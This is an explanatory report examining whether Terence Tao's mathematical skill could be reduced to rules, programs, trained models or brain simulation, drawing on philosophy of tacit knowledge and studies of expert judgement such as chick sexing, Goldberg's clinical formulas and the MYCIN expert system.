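# Whether Terence Tao's mathematical ability can be reduced to a formal rule or a simulation

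## What it would mean to reproduce Terence Tao's ability

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose ability is the usual example of a skill that nobody can write down. People who work on artificial intelligence sometimes measure AI against him. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who heads the nonprofit Convergent Research, recalled a friend telling him that to create a super-intelligent AI, "all we need to do is digitize the brain of Terry Tao." Marblestone replied that uploading Tao is still some way off, and spent the rest of the essay on a nearer-term project, digitizing mathematical research.

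The friend assumed that Tao's ability sits in his brain, that a computer could hold a description of it, that somebody could get that description, and that copying Tao is a sensible way to get what he can do. Any of these assumptions could be false while the others are true. In this report, a skill is a reliable ability to do well at a kind of task, including cases the person has not met before. A student who has memorised the answers to fifty problems but cannot do the fifty-first does not have the skill.

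### Tao's record

Most of what anyone has measured about Tao dates from his childhood. The fullest record is Clements (1984), *Terence Tao*. Clements, a researcher in mathematics education, first visited the family in Adelaide on 16 July 1983, the day before Tao turned eight, and gave him a standard 60-question school test. Tao answered every question correctly. The average student in Year 12, the last year of Australian schooling, could expect to score 53, and none of the very bright primary-school children Clements had previously tested had scored above 57. A month earlier, Tao had come 19th among about 2,000 South Australian Year 11 entrants in a national competition. That November he unofficially sat a three-hour university-entrance paper, finished in under two hours and scored 93%.

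At age eight, Tao scored remarkably high on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college-entrance test, though accounts of the score differ. A postscript to Clements's article gives 720, from an unofficial sitting that Tao's father reported, while the New York Times Magazine's *The Singular Mind of Terry Tao* (2015) gives 760. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students, he won bronze in 1986, silver in 1987 and gold in 1988, the year he turned thirteen. MacTutor's *Terence Chi-Shen Tao*, an online biography, lists him as the youngest gold medallist up to that time.

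His adult record is harder to put in numbers. He took his doctorate at 20, became a full professor at 24 and won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at 31. Colleagues tend to single out his breadth. *Terence Tao*, a profile from the Brazilian mathematics institute IMPA, lists harmonic analysis (which breaks functions into waves), partial differential equations (which describe fluids, heat and much else), several kinds of combinatorics, and compressed sensing (which recovers a signal from few measurements). Most mathematicians specialise in far fewer areas. The Fields Medal citation compared one of his results, in an area new to him, to an English-language novelist suddenly writing the definitive Russian novel.

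Tao's childhood test scores may not reflect the same ability as his later theorems, and Tao himself doubts that they do. He told the New York Times Magazine that his early mathematics was like knowing music only from practising scales. He also failed a university physics exam at 12, having not studied for it, and soon struggled in his oral examination at Princeton after some last-minute cramming. A machine that matched every score in Clements's article would therefore have reproduced a very gifted schoolboy, but Marblestone's friend presumably wanted to reproduce the researcher.

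### The parts of the ability

Mathematical research includes choosing problems, guessing which strategy will succeed, carrying out and checking proofs, explaining them, and working with other people. A person or a machine can be good at some of these and poor at others, so each needs its own test.

As a child, Tao imagined that "a committee would hand me problems to solve", but researchers have to find their own. This step is easy to overlook because so many accounts of mathematics start after it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) splits problem solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, winning the community's acceptance, and absorbing the result into the standard theory. All five assume that somebody has already picked an open problem. In a post that September, Tao (2026) called the identification of a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource",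 now that AI tools can solve many problems soon after they become known. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a release from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that also lists identifying promising questions among the tasks for which human expertise will remain essential. This is a forecast by mathematicians about their own usefulness and may be wrong, but it shows that they consider choosing a problem a separate task.

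Once mathematicians have a problem, they have to guess what might work on it. Tao once read a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow, felt sure it was wrong well before he could say why, and then set out to show that any proof using the same approach would fail. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe the "smell" that experienced mathematicians pick up from an argument before checking its steps. Guessing well can also help mathematicians find useful ideas in other people's failed proofs. When Tao and Ben Green proved in 2004 that there are evenly spaced sequences of primes, such as 3, 7 and 11, of every length, they used part of an earlier proof that readers had rejected as incorrect.

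Carrying out a plan is a separate skill, and the young Tao was less impressive at it. Clements asked him how many times one would write the digit 1 in listing the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The answer is 50,000, and Tao's total was far too low. Clements thought the strategy was sound and blamed arithmetic slips, but Tao counted 10 ones among the two-digit numbers, where there are 19, which looks like a fault in the method itself. People can therefore disagree about where strategy stops and execution starts. Checking is easier to isolate. On another question, Tao correctly found an average speed of 24 km/h, then switched to the wrong answer, 25, when Clements asked which was right. Clements noted that Tao disliked checking his work and preferred to move on to something new.

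He also noted that the boy took no pride in setting out his work for others and wrote just enough to show that he could do the problem. By 2015 Tao had written 16 books and kept a widely read blog on mathematics, so he seems to have learned to explain mathematics years after he learned to solve problems. The gap between the two abilities may be wider in machines. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to meet more and more cases in which the ability to prove a theorem is separate from the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proof. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture, Tao (2026) describes current AI as "extremely jagged", astounding at problems whose answers a computer can check and inadequate at some other tasks, both in mathematics and outside it. A single score for "mathematical ability" would hide these differences.

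Collaboration is the part of Tao's work that digitizing his brain would reproduce least well. By the time he won the Fields Medal, he had made discoveries with more than 30 collaborators. He and Green came from different fields, finished their theorem in about two months, and drew on the work of many earlier mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) recounts a 2014 panel where he predicted projects with hundreds of participants, whose results computers might check. Some of what produces his theorems is therefore in other people's minds or in published work. A copy of his brain would retain his side of these working relationships, but colleagues would still have to decide whether to work with it.

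### Four senses of "reduce"

To say that Tao's ability reduces to something a computer can run could mean any of four things.

1. An explicit rule captures it: instructions that someone without the skill could read and follow to get the expert's results.
2. Some program captures it, where a program is any finite procedure a computer can carry out, whether or not a person can understand it.
3. A trained model captures it. This is a program whose numerical settings come from learning on data or feedback, with nobody writing them by hand.
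4. A simulation of the person captures it. The strict version is a brain emulation, a simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

People are working on more than one of these. Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes the mathematician Timothy Gowers looking for explicit rules by trying to turn introspection about how people find proofs into hand-written algorithms. It also covers a trained model, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained on proofs that software had checked. His friend's remark is about a simulation.

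The four can give different answers for the same task, such as choosing how to split a problem. Mathematicians often prove a statement by dividing it into cases, and a bad division does not lead to a proof. Suppose the aim is to show that every square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. One could treat even and odd numbers separately, or primes and non-primes. Splitting into even and odd works because an even number 2k has square 4k², and an odd number 2k + 1 has square 4k² + 4k + 1. Knowing whether the number is prime does not help. For an exercise like this, a teacher can state a rule, roughly "split according to the property that the conclusion depends on", and a student can follow it.

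In research, a mathematician might have to choose between splitting a function by the size of its values and splitting it by frequency, when either would take weeks of work. Suppose Tao is shown a hundred such pairs, picks the better split ninety times, and cannot say how. The teacher's rule doesn't help here, because it requires knowing what the conclusion depends on, and nobody knows that yet. Unless somebody finds a better one, Tao's ability cannot be reduced to an explicit rule.

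If any program counts, Tao's ability can be reproduced, almost trivially. There are only finitely many problem statements of up to ten pages. For each pair of ways to split a problem, either one leads to a shorter proof or neither does. So a finite table of right answers exists, and a program that looked them up would beat Tao. Nobody has this table, which would be too large to store and could be compiled only by solving the problems first. But because it exists, an argument that no program can match mathematicians cannot rest on a finite set of problems like these.

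For a trained model, the answer has to come from a test. Researchers would train it on many pairs of splits and their outcomes, then try it on new problems. If it also chose well ninety times in a hundred, it would have this part of the skill, even though nobody could read a rule from its parameters. It might fail simply because published papers mostly record the split that worked and leave out the abandoned ones.

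A faithful simulation of Tao would make the same choices he does, including the ten mistakes. Nobody can build one today, and whether one is possible depends on facts about brains and scanning, not about splitting problems.

Explicit rules, trained models and brain emulations can all run on a computer, so reproducing Tao's ability with any of them would also reproduce it in the any-program sense. Showing that no expert follows rules, however, would not rule out reproducing it with a trained model or a simulation.

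### Existing, being understood, being obtainable

Much of the disagreement about whether expertise is "formalizable" comes from conflating three questions: whether a formal description of the skill exists, whether anyone could know and understand it, and whether anyone could obtain it in a usable form with the time, data and money that people actually have. "Formal description" here includes explicit rules, programs and trained models.

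The table of splits exists, but nobody could obtain it. If a trained model passed the test, its makers would have obtained it without understanding how it chooses. In chess, a program can be understood but impossible to use. A program for perfect play is easy to write. It follows every possible line to its end, then works backwards to find the best move. Any programmer can see why it is correct, but no computer could finish the calculation from the opening position.

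Mixing these up leads to two mistakes. One is to conclude that no description exists because no expert can state the rule, when a description could exist that no expert can state. Marblestone's friend made roughly the opposite mistake. If the brain is a physical object, then perhaps a description of it exists, but "all we need to do" is a claim about obtaining one, and the physics of brains does not establish that claim.

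### Copying the skill and copying the person

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "letter" contains six letter tokens but only four letter types: l, e, t and r. Type-level reproduction of Tao's ability means reproducing that kind of ability in some person or machine, while token-level reproduction means reproducing Tao himself, including his memories and attachments.

Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, approaches this distinction through Walter Benjamin, the German critic who wrote about how photography and film affected the standing of original artworks. For Benjamin, a painting is a particular object with a particular history, and a copy only refers to it. Enayat observes that a theorem is different, at least in its truth. The Pythagorean theorem holds whoever found it, although its name and its place in the culture are tied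 to one man.

Someone who wants Tao's mathematical skill needs only the type, an ability of the same kind as his. A machine would supply it if it chose problems, found strategies, and proved and explained results as well as Tao does on problems new to both, even if it resembled him in no other way. The type can be defined loosely, as the ability to do research across five fields, or much more tightly, as the ability to attack a given problem the way Tao would. The tighter the definition, the closer it comes to describing one man. Someone who wanted Tao's own opinion or his company would need the token, Tao himself.

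Marblestone's friend had a type-level goal, a super-intelligent AI, and proposed a token-level way of reaching it, copying Tao's brain. One argument for this is that Tao's brain already works, so a sufficiently exact copy would work too, even if nobody understood why. But exact copying can't isolate his mathematical ability, so it would also reproduce his attachment to his children, his habit of losing things, and the "completist streak" that made him give up computer games.

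## What experts know but cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot state. A mathematician who picks the better of two strategies 90% of the time, but cannot say how, has it. The best-known argument that no explicit rule could replace such knowledge goes back to 1945, when the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that being clever is different from knowing a lot of truths.

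### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The weak player could memorise them all and still play badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it or can't see how it applies to the position. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve this, because he would have to know how to apply that one too.

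Ryle found the same pattern in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw a conclusion from premises.

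Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An expert does well in cases that are new to them.
2. To use a rule in a new case, a person has to recognise that it fits and work out what it requires.
3. People can do this well or badly, so applying a rule is itself a skill.
4. If that skill consisted of knowing a further rule, the person would have to apply the further rule as well, and so on without end.
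5. So at some point people apply rules without consulting another rule.

It is hard to deny that some ability always lies outside the rules, but the argument doesn't show how much. Anyone who follows written instructions for long multiplication also relies on abilities that the instructions don't teach, such as reading digits and keeping columns straight. The instructions work because nearly everyone has those abilities. Showing that Tao's skill has no explicit rule requires the further premise that the abilities left over after experts have explained all they can are ones only experts have. Ryle's example of a chess player makes this premise plausible for chess, but the player is fictional.

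The regress is no obstacle to programs, because a computer's circuits carry out each instruction without looking up a rule for how to do so. Ryle himself thought it was "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in "Knowing How" (2001), arguing that to know how to ride a bicycle is to know the fact that a certain way of moving is a way for you to ride one. They pointed out that "knows how to" behaves grammatically like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which report knowledge of facts. They also denied that using a fact takes a separate act of considering it. People open doors because they know that turning the handle works, without stopping to think about it, so the regress never starts.

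They add that the rider must grasp the fact in a practical way, which a person can do without being able to describe the movement. So even if they are right and Tao's skill is knowledge of facts, a student would still have no instructions to follow. The dispute may also be partly about words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle used "knowledge-that" to mean considering instructions in order to guide what one does, which is much narrower than knowing a fact.

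Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a related difficulty about a much simpler rule. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil gets it right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier numbers fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" as well as they fit "add 2". The teacher can explain what she meant, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. For Wittgenstein, people agree on how to continue because they have had similar training and share a practice.

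This applies even to adding 2, which is about as easy to formalise as anything, so it can't show that Tao's judgement is especially hard to formalise. But it does suggest that what counts as continuing correctly may depend partly on other people, so some of a mathematician's knowledge may not be held by one person alone.

### Laws that nobody consults

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he had explained that cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side they are starting to fall to. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply. Few cyclists know this formula, and it wouldn't help a beginner, who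 couldn't do the calculation in time, but it might help an engineer build a robot that rides a bicycle.

Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test, drew a distinction that applies to this example. It did so in reply to an objection called "the argument from informality of behaviour", which starts from the premise that nobody can write down what a person should do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, but a faulty signal might show both. Turing accepted this premise. The rest of the objection is that people would be no better than machines if they had a complete set of rules to live by, and that since they have no such set, they are not machines. This is a fallacy. The same reasoning would show that a dog doesn't have four legs, because it would have four legs if it were a cat, and it is not a cat.

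Turing suspected that people are drawn to the argument that humans can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do, since they confuse "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts a person can consciously follow. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, for example that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The argument is more logical if it is about laws, but then somebody has to show that complete laws of behaviour don't exist, and failing to find them doesn't show that. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a new number. Similarly, an observer who could find no pattern in Tao's choices would not have shown that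 no laws govern them.

Turing's reply removes an objection to a program for human skill, but it does not show that such a program exists. He noted that something can be governed by laws without working in separate steps the way a digital computer does.

### From rules to intuition

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, tried to supply the premise that Ryle's argument lacks by describing how real people become skilled. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, drew on interviews with pilots, flight manuals, an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, and research on how chess players see the board. The brothers later revised the stages, and Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, gives them as follows:

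1. A **novice** follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reads 10.
2. An **advanced beginner** also uses cues that take experience to recognise, and changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing.
3. A **competent** performer has too much to attend to, so picks a plan and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. A chess player might decide to attack the king and accept losses elsewhere.
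4. A **proficient** performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do about it. A driver feels that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake.
5. An **expert** sees what to do as well, and the driver's foot comes off the accelerator without any decision.

Even at the second stage, the advice is what Polanyi called a maxim, not an explicit rule. A maxim is useful only to someone who has some understanding of the activity. For example, telling a learner to listen for a racing engine doesn't help if they can't recognize the sound.

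To test part of this, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker master. So strong chess doesn't require much conscious, step-by-step calculation, at least at that speed. But Kaplan could not report what his brain was doing instead, and the experiment doesn't rule out that it was using a very large number of stored procedures.

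The 1980 report also cites an experiment on logic. Twenty-four people had to say which of four items to turn over to check whether an "if… then" rule had been broken. When the items were envelopes and the rule was that sealed letters need a fivepenny stamp, 22 got it right. With arbitrary symbols in place of envelopes and stamps, only 7 did, though the logic was identical. They were evidently not applying a general rule of logic in both cases. Again, a program could behave the same way if it had learned about letters and stamps separately.

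In 1980 the Dreyfus brothers conceded that there was "no in-principle argument" against the brain's storing experience as abstract rules, only a complete lack of evidence that it does. In 2004 Stuart Dreyfus wrote that an expert in a normal situation does not solve problems or "even think". This claim is about what expertise is like for the expert, and Turing's distinction applies to it as much as to the driver at the traffic light.

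The model fits mathematical research less well than it fits driving. Dreyfus accepts that experts still calculate in unfamiliar situations, and an unsolved problem is one. Tao's advice page *On requests for career advice* describes research as months of patient work, eliminating one approach after another, with "remarkably few" moments of sudden insight. He may use intuition to choose which approach to try, but he spends most of his time on reasoning that he could write down.

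### What experts could say but don't

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but nobody has stated it, perhaps because it is secret or because the expert doesn't realise that the listener needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain, like a cyclist's ability to balance. Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community, and people pick it up by living there, as when they learn which remarks are rude. Collins thought machines could in principle have the first two kinds, but that the third was the real obstacle because nobody knew how to make a machine a member of a society.

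There is good evidence that experts have a lot of relational tacit knowledge. In a 2014 study at the University of Southern California, Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. Compared with a full list of steps compiled from structured interviews with surgeons, the lessons left out 73% of the decisions on average. When interviewed, the same surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after detailed questions. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review of such interview methods, similarly reports that medical experts omit about 70% of decisions. It also reports a meta-analysis in which teaching based on these interviews improved learning by about 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect.

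Three surgeons are a small sample, but even a larger one would miss anything surgeons cannot put into words under any amount of questioning, because the full list of steps came from what surgeons said. The study therefore measures only how much experts forget to mention.

Experts can also describe a rule they don't use. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite research in which judges followed published guidelines on bail and sentencing when they knew they were in an experiment. In court, where researchers observed them unobtrusively, the same judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. A rule based on the experiment would not have described how they decided real cases.

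Mathematicians leave things out of their written work, even though every step of a proof must be justified. Translating a proof from paper into a form that a proof assistant can check reveals a lot of "invisible mathematics", according to Emily Riehl, a Johns Hopkins mathematician quoted in a Boston Review essay. Klowden and Tao point out that the trial and error behind a proof usually goes unpublished too.

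The geometer William Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought the loss was worst in writing. His *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* says that one specialist can often explain the solution of a major problem to another in minutes. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages, which specialists need hours or days to read. In person, people draw, gesture, make sound effects and ask about whatever confuses them. Thurston tried to put his real thoughts about three-dimensional spaces into notes, which eventually went to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring and that their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section.

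Mathematicians can pass on much that is never published. That doesn't make it an explicit rule, because Thurston's quick explanations work only between people who already share a field.

### The mathematician's sense of smell

Mathematicians can state some of what goes into the "smell" of an argument. Klowden and Tao say one component of a good smell is that the argument gives insight, meaning a reader can tell which steps are difficult, which are new and which are routine. This is sensible to look for because a proof with a clear strategy will often survive a misplaced minus sign. They also cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong.

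*On requests for career advice* contains another such test. When a problem seems to solve itself almost effortlessly, a mathematician can check whether the same method would also prove something stronger that is known to be false. Following this advice requires seeing what else the method would prove, which a beginner usually can't do. Much of the advice that mathematicians give about judgement likewise consists of maxims in Polanyi's sense, and Tao calls his own suggestions "generic platitudes".

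Tao's account of how people acquire this judgement differs from the Dreyfus brothers'. A philosophy blog post, *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), discusses his three stages. In the pre-rigorous stage, students work informally with examples and pictures, for instance by thinking of a derivative as a slope. In the rigorous stage, they learn precise definitions and proofs. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition but can make an informal argument rigorous when needed. Tao's students therefore start with intuition, whereas the Dreyfus novice starts with rules. Tao's experts also remain able to use the rules. He writes on his advice page that the purpose of rigour is to destroy bad intuition and sharpen good intuition.

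Mathematics has complete explicit rules for checking each step of a formal proof, but hardly any for choosing the next one. Logic permits a huge number of next steps at every point, and Turing observed that a brilliant reasoner differs from a "footling" one in which steps they choose, since both may reason soundly.

Mathematicians may not think with the definitions they publish. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh writes that he does not really know the axioms for a group, one of the basic objects of algebra. When he has to teach them, he imagines some examples and non-examples, then writes down properties until they separate the two. He and his collaborators worked out a large part of a theory about another kind of object before they had the five axioms that now define it. They began with tacit knowledge and later wrote some of it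 down, so experts can sometimes learn to state what they at first could not.

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that this thinking is not mainly verbal. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned people while they judged whether advanced statements were true. According to lecture slides by Dehaene (2017), the subjects were 15 professional mathematicians and 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences, and they made these judgements quickly and intuitively. Statements about algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all activated much the same frontal, parietal and temporal regions, but only in the mathematicians. These regions lay largely outside the brain's language areas and overlapped with ones that respond to numbers in everybody. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual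 experience in mathematical development*, found a similar network in blind mathematicians, so the network doesn't depend on having seen diagrams.

These findings show where the activity is, but very little about whether anyone could describe or program it. A pocket calculator has no language areas, yet it follows formal rules. Judging a statement in a few seconds is also only a small part of research. The scans also don't show how experts come to differ from other people. To find out, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari suggested, in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and watching what changes. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) partly answered the question in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*. They followed children from preschool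 into their first school years and found that the basic network was there before schooling, which then refined it.

In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, an article about earlier AI models, Tao said that AI lacked a sense of smell for proofs but that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and go, had in some sense developed one for board positions. It could recognize that a position was good for white without being able to explain why. If that description is fair, a program can have a tacit skill.

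### Knowledge that belongs to a community

As a graduate student, Thurston distrusted how mathematicians decided what they could take for granted. Some results that everyone used had no written source, and some published theorems were generally known to be false. When he asked people, they would explain or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge was embedded "in the minds and in the social fabric" of the people working on a topic, and that documents supported this knowledge but were secondary.

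This kind of knowledge can also disappear while the papers survive. Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published the most important of them. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and students had stopped entering it. His papers assumed a background that few readers shared, and by the 1990s he thought hardly anyone understood the subject as well as people had at the time.

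Thurston had a stake in the debate because, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was defending his own work, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited in an article warning against speculative mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of his "extraordinary power" should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Thurston had also said that the pattern varied, and that in more algebraic fields the documents might contain much more of the knowledge.

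The strongest candidate for collective knowledge is the judgement of which mathematics is worth doing. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, Tao observed that some mathematicians pursue beauty, some applications and some technical difficulty, yet over time they tend to agree on what is good. Collins's view would suggest that they agree because they belong to the same community, so a machine would have to join that community to acquire their taste. Tao's explanation is that some mathematics is objectively good, and people with different values reach it by different routes. If he is right, a machine might reach it too without joining the community.

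## Attempts to write expert skill down as rules

Researchers can test how much of a skill a written rule captures by giving the rule to novices or a computer and comparing their results with the expert's. They have done this for several skills that experts describe as intuition. Simple rules did surprisingly well at sexing chicks and at some kinds of diagnosis, but much less well at chess and at finding proofs.

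### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, but day-old males and females look almost identical. To tell them apart, a professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 birds an hour and get over 98% right, but many say they don't know how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes a sexer whose colleague told him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Philosophers and psychologists have made chick sexing a standard example of a skill that its experts can't explain.

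In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) found that much of the skill of telling male chicks from female ones fits on one sheet of paper. Biederman, who studied perception, had tried and failed, on and off for almost two decades, to see the difference in a published figure. The two researchers watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. When they compared the circled areas, they saw a bump that was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Their sheet told readers where to find the bump, then to answer "male" if it looked round, like a ball or a watermelon, and "female" if it looked pointed or flat.

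They tested the sheet on students and faculty members who had never sexed a chick. People who read it for about a minute improved from 60.5% to 84% correct on 18 pictures, while others who took the test twice without it fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. After reading the sheet, the novices also had trouble with more of the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. All five professionals got one female wrong because the camera angle made her bump look convex. One would expect that mistake from people who relied on the bump's shape, whether or not they knew they were doing so.

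The novices hadn't overtaken the professionals at the job itself. The pictures came from a 1941 catalogue of mostly rare and difficult types, and a sexer holding a live bird can vary the pressure to see the bump change shape. If each type is weighted by how often it occurs, the instructed novices' expected accuracy is 89.8%, which is still too low for the job. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer there had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything, and at 89.8% would have owed the hatchery about $2.70 for every hundred birds.

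The professionals estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months. They took two to six years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn rare types, and one sexer counted 45 types for each sex. So a short rule works for the common types, but the rare ones need a long list of exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar thought sexers could learn the rare types much faster from an album of them, but didn't test one.

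Horsey argues that experts who seem to see the answer all at once are using separate cues without being aware of it. For example, most readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, but when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, people often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. An expert's failure to name a cue is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Finding the cue can still be hard. People farmed poultry for millennia before anyone worked out, in the 1920s, how to sex a day-old chick.

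### A formula fitted to a judge

Researchers can also extract a rule from an expert's decisions without questioning the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists, each of whom had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings. Psychologists generally believed that this task required reading the scores together, because the meaning of one score depended on the others.

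A linear model of one psychologist ignores all such dependence. To build it, a researcher:

1. lists the 11 scores for each patient, along with the psychologist's rating;
2. finds 11 weights, one for each score, such that multiplying the scores by their weights and adding up the results comes as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings (by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible);
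3. applies the same weights to a new patient's scores.

The formula only imitates the psychologist and does not use the true diagnoses. Yet in 25 of the 29 cases, its ratings matched the true diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did.

A formula fitted to a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist, who may rate the same profile differently on different days because of tiredness or distraction. Fitting one set of weights to hundreds of ratings averages out most of this random variation. However, the formula also loses any useful judgment that a weighted sum can't express, such as worrying about a high score on one scale only when another score is low. The formula is more accurate than the psychologist only when removing the random variation helps more than losing these judgments hurts.

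Goldberg's equations separate the two effects. Accuracy here means correlation with the true diagnosis, and there are four other quantities:

- R_s is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula that imitates them.
- R_e is the correlation between the true diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores.
- G is the correlation between the imitating formula and that best possible sum.
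- C is the correlation between what the imitating formula misses in the ratings and what the best possible sum misses in the diagnoses.

Then:

Accuracy of the formula = G × R_e

Accuracy of the psychologist = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is about 0.24 from the first term plus 0.05 from the second, or 0.29, close to the average of 0.28 that Goldberg reports. Switching to the formula adds about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and loses about 0.05 by leaving out good judgement. So the psychologists did know something about how the scores interact, but that knowledge raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

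When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. But the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average had an accuracy of only 0.33. This fits the explanation, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that a formula would remove.

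The rules did succeed here, but the psychologists they outperformed were not very accurate. The best psychologist had an accuracy of only 0.39. A formula that Goldberg had derived earlier from the true diagnoses reached 0.44. It adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, so it can be calculated by hand.

A formula can beat an expert without containing what the expert knows. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights can beat real judges, so long as each cue counts in the right direction. A later article by Dawes, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, gives an example in which the task was to predict how faculty would later rate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and an index of selectivity correlated 0.48 with those ratings, while the admissions committee's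 judgement correlated 0.19. If almost any weights will do, the useful knowledge lies mostly in choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

Someone could fit a formula to Tao's choices between proof strategies in the same way. They would first have to describe each strategy as a list of numbers, and knowing which features to measure may be most of the skill.

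### MYCIN and the cost of asking experts

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford tried to write down a much larger skill by interviewing the people who had it. Their program, MYCIN, was an early expert system, a program that reasons from rules collected from specialists. It advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book about the project, shows one of these rules. If an organism is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9. To reach a diagnosis, MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the rules that could support it, then prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required.

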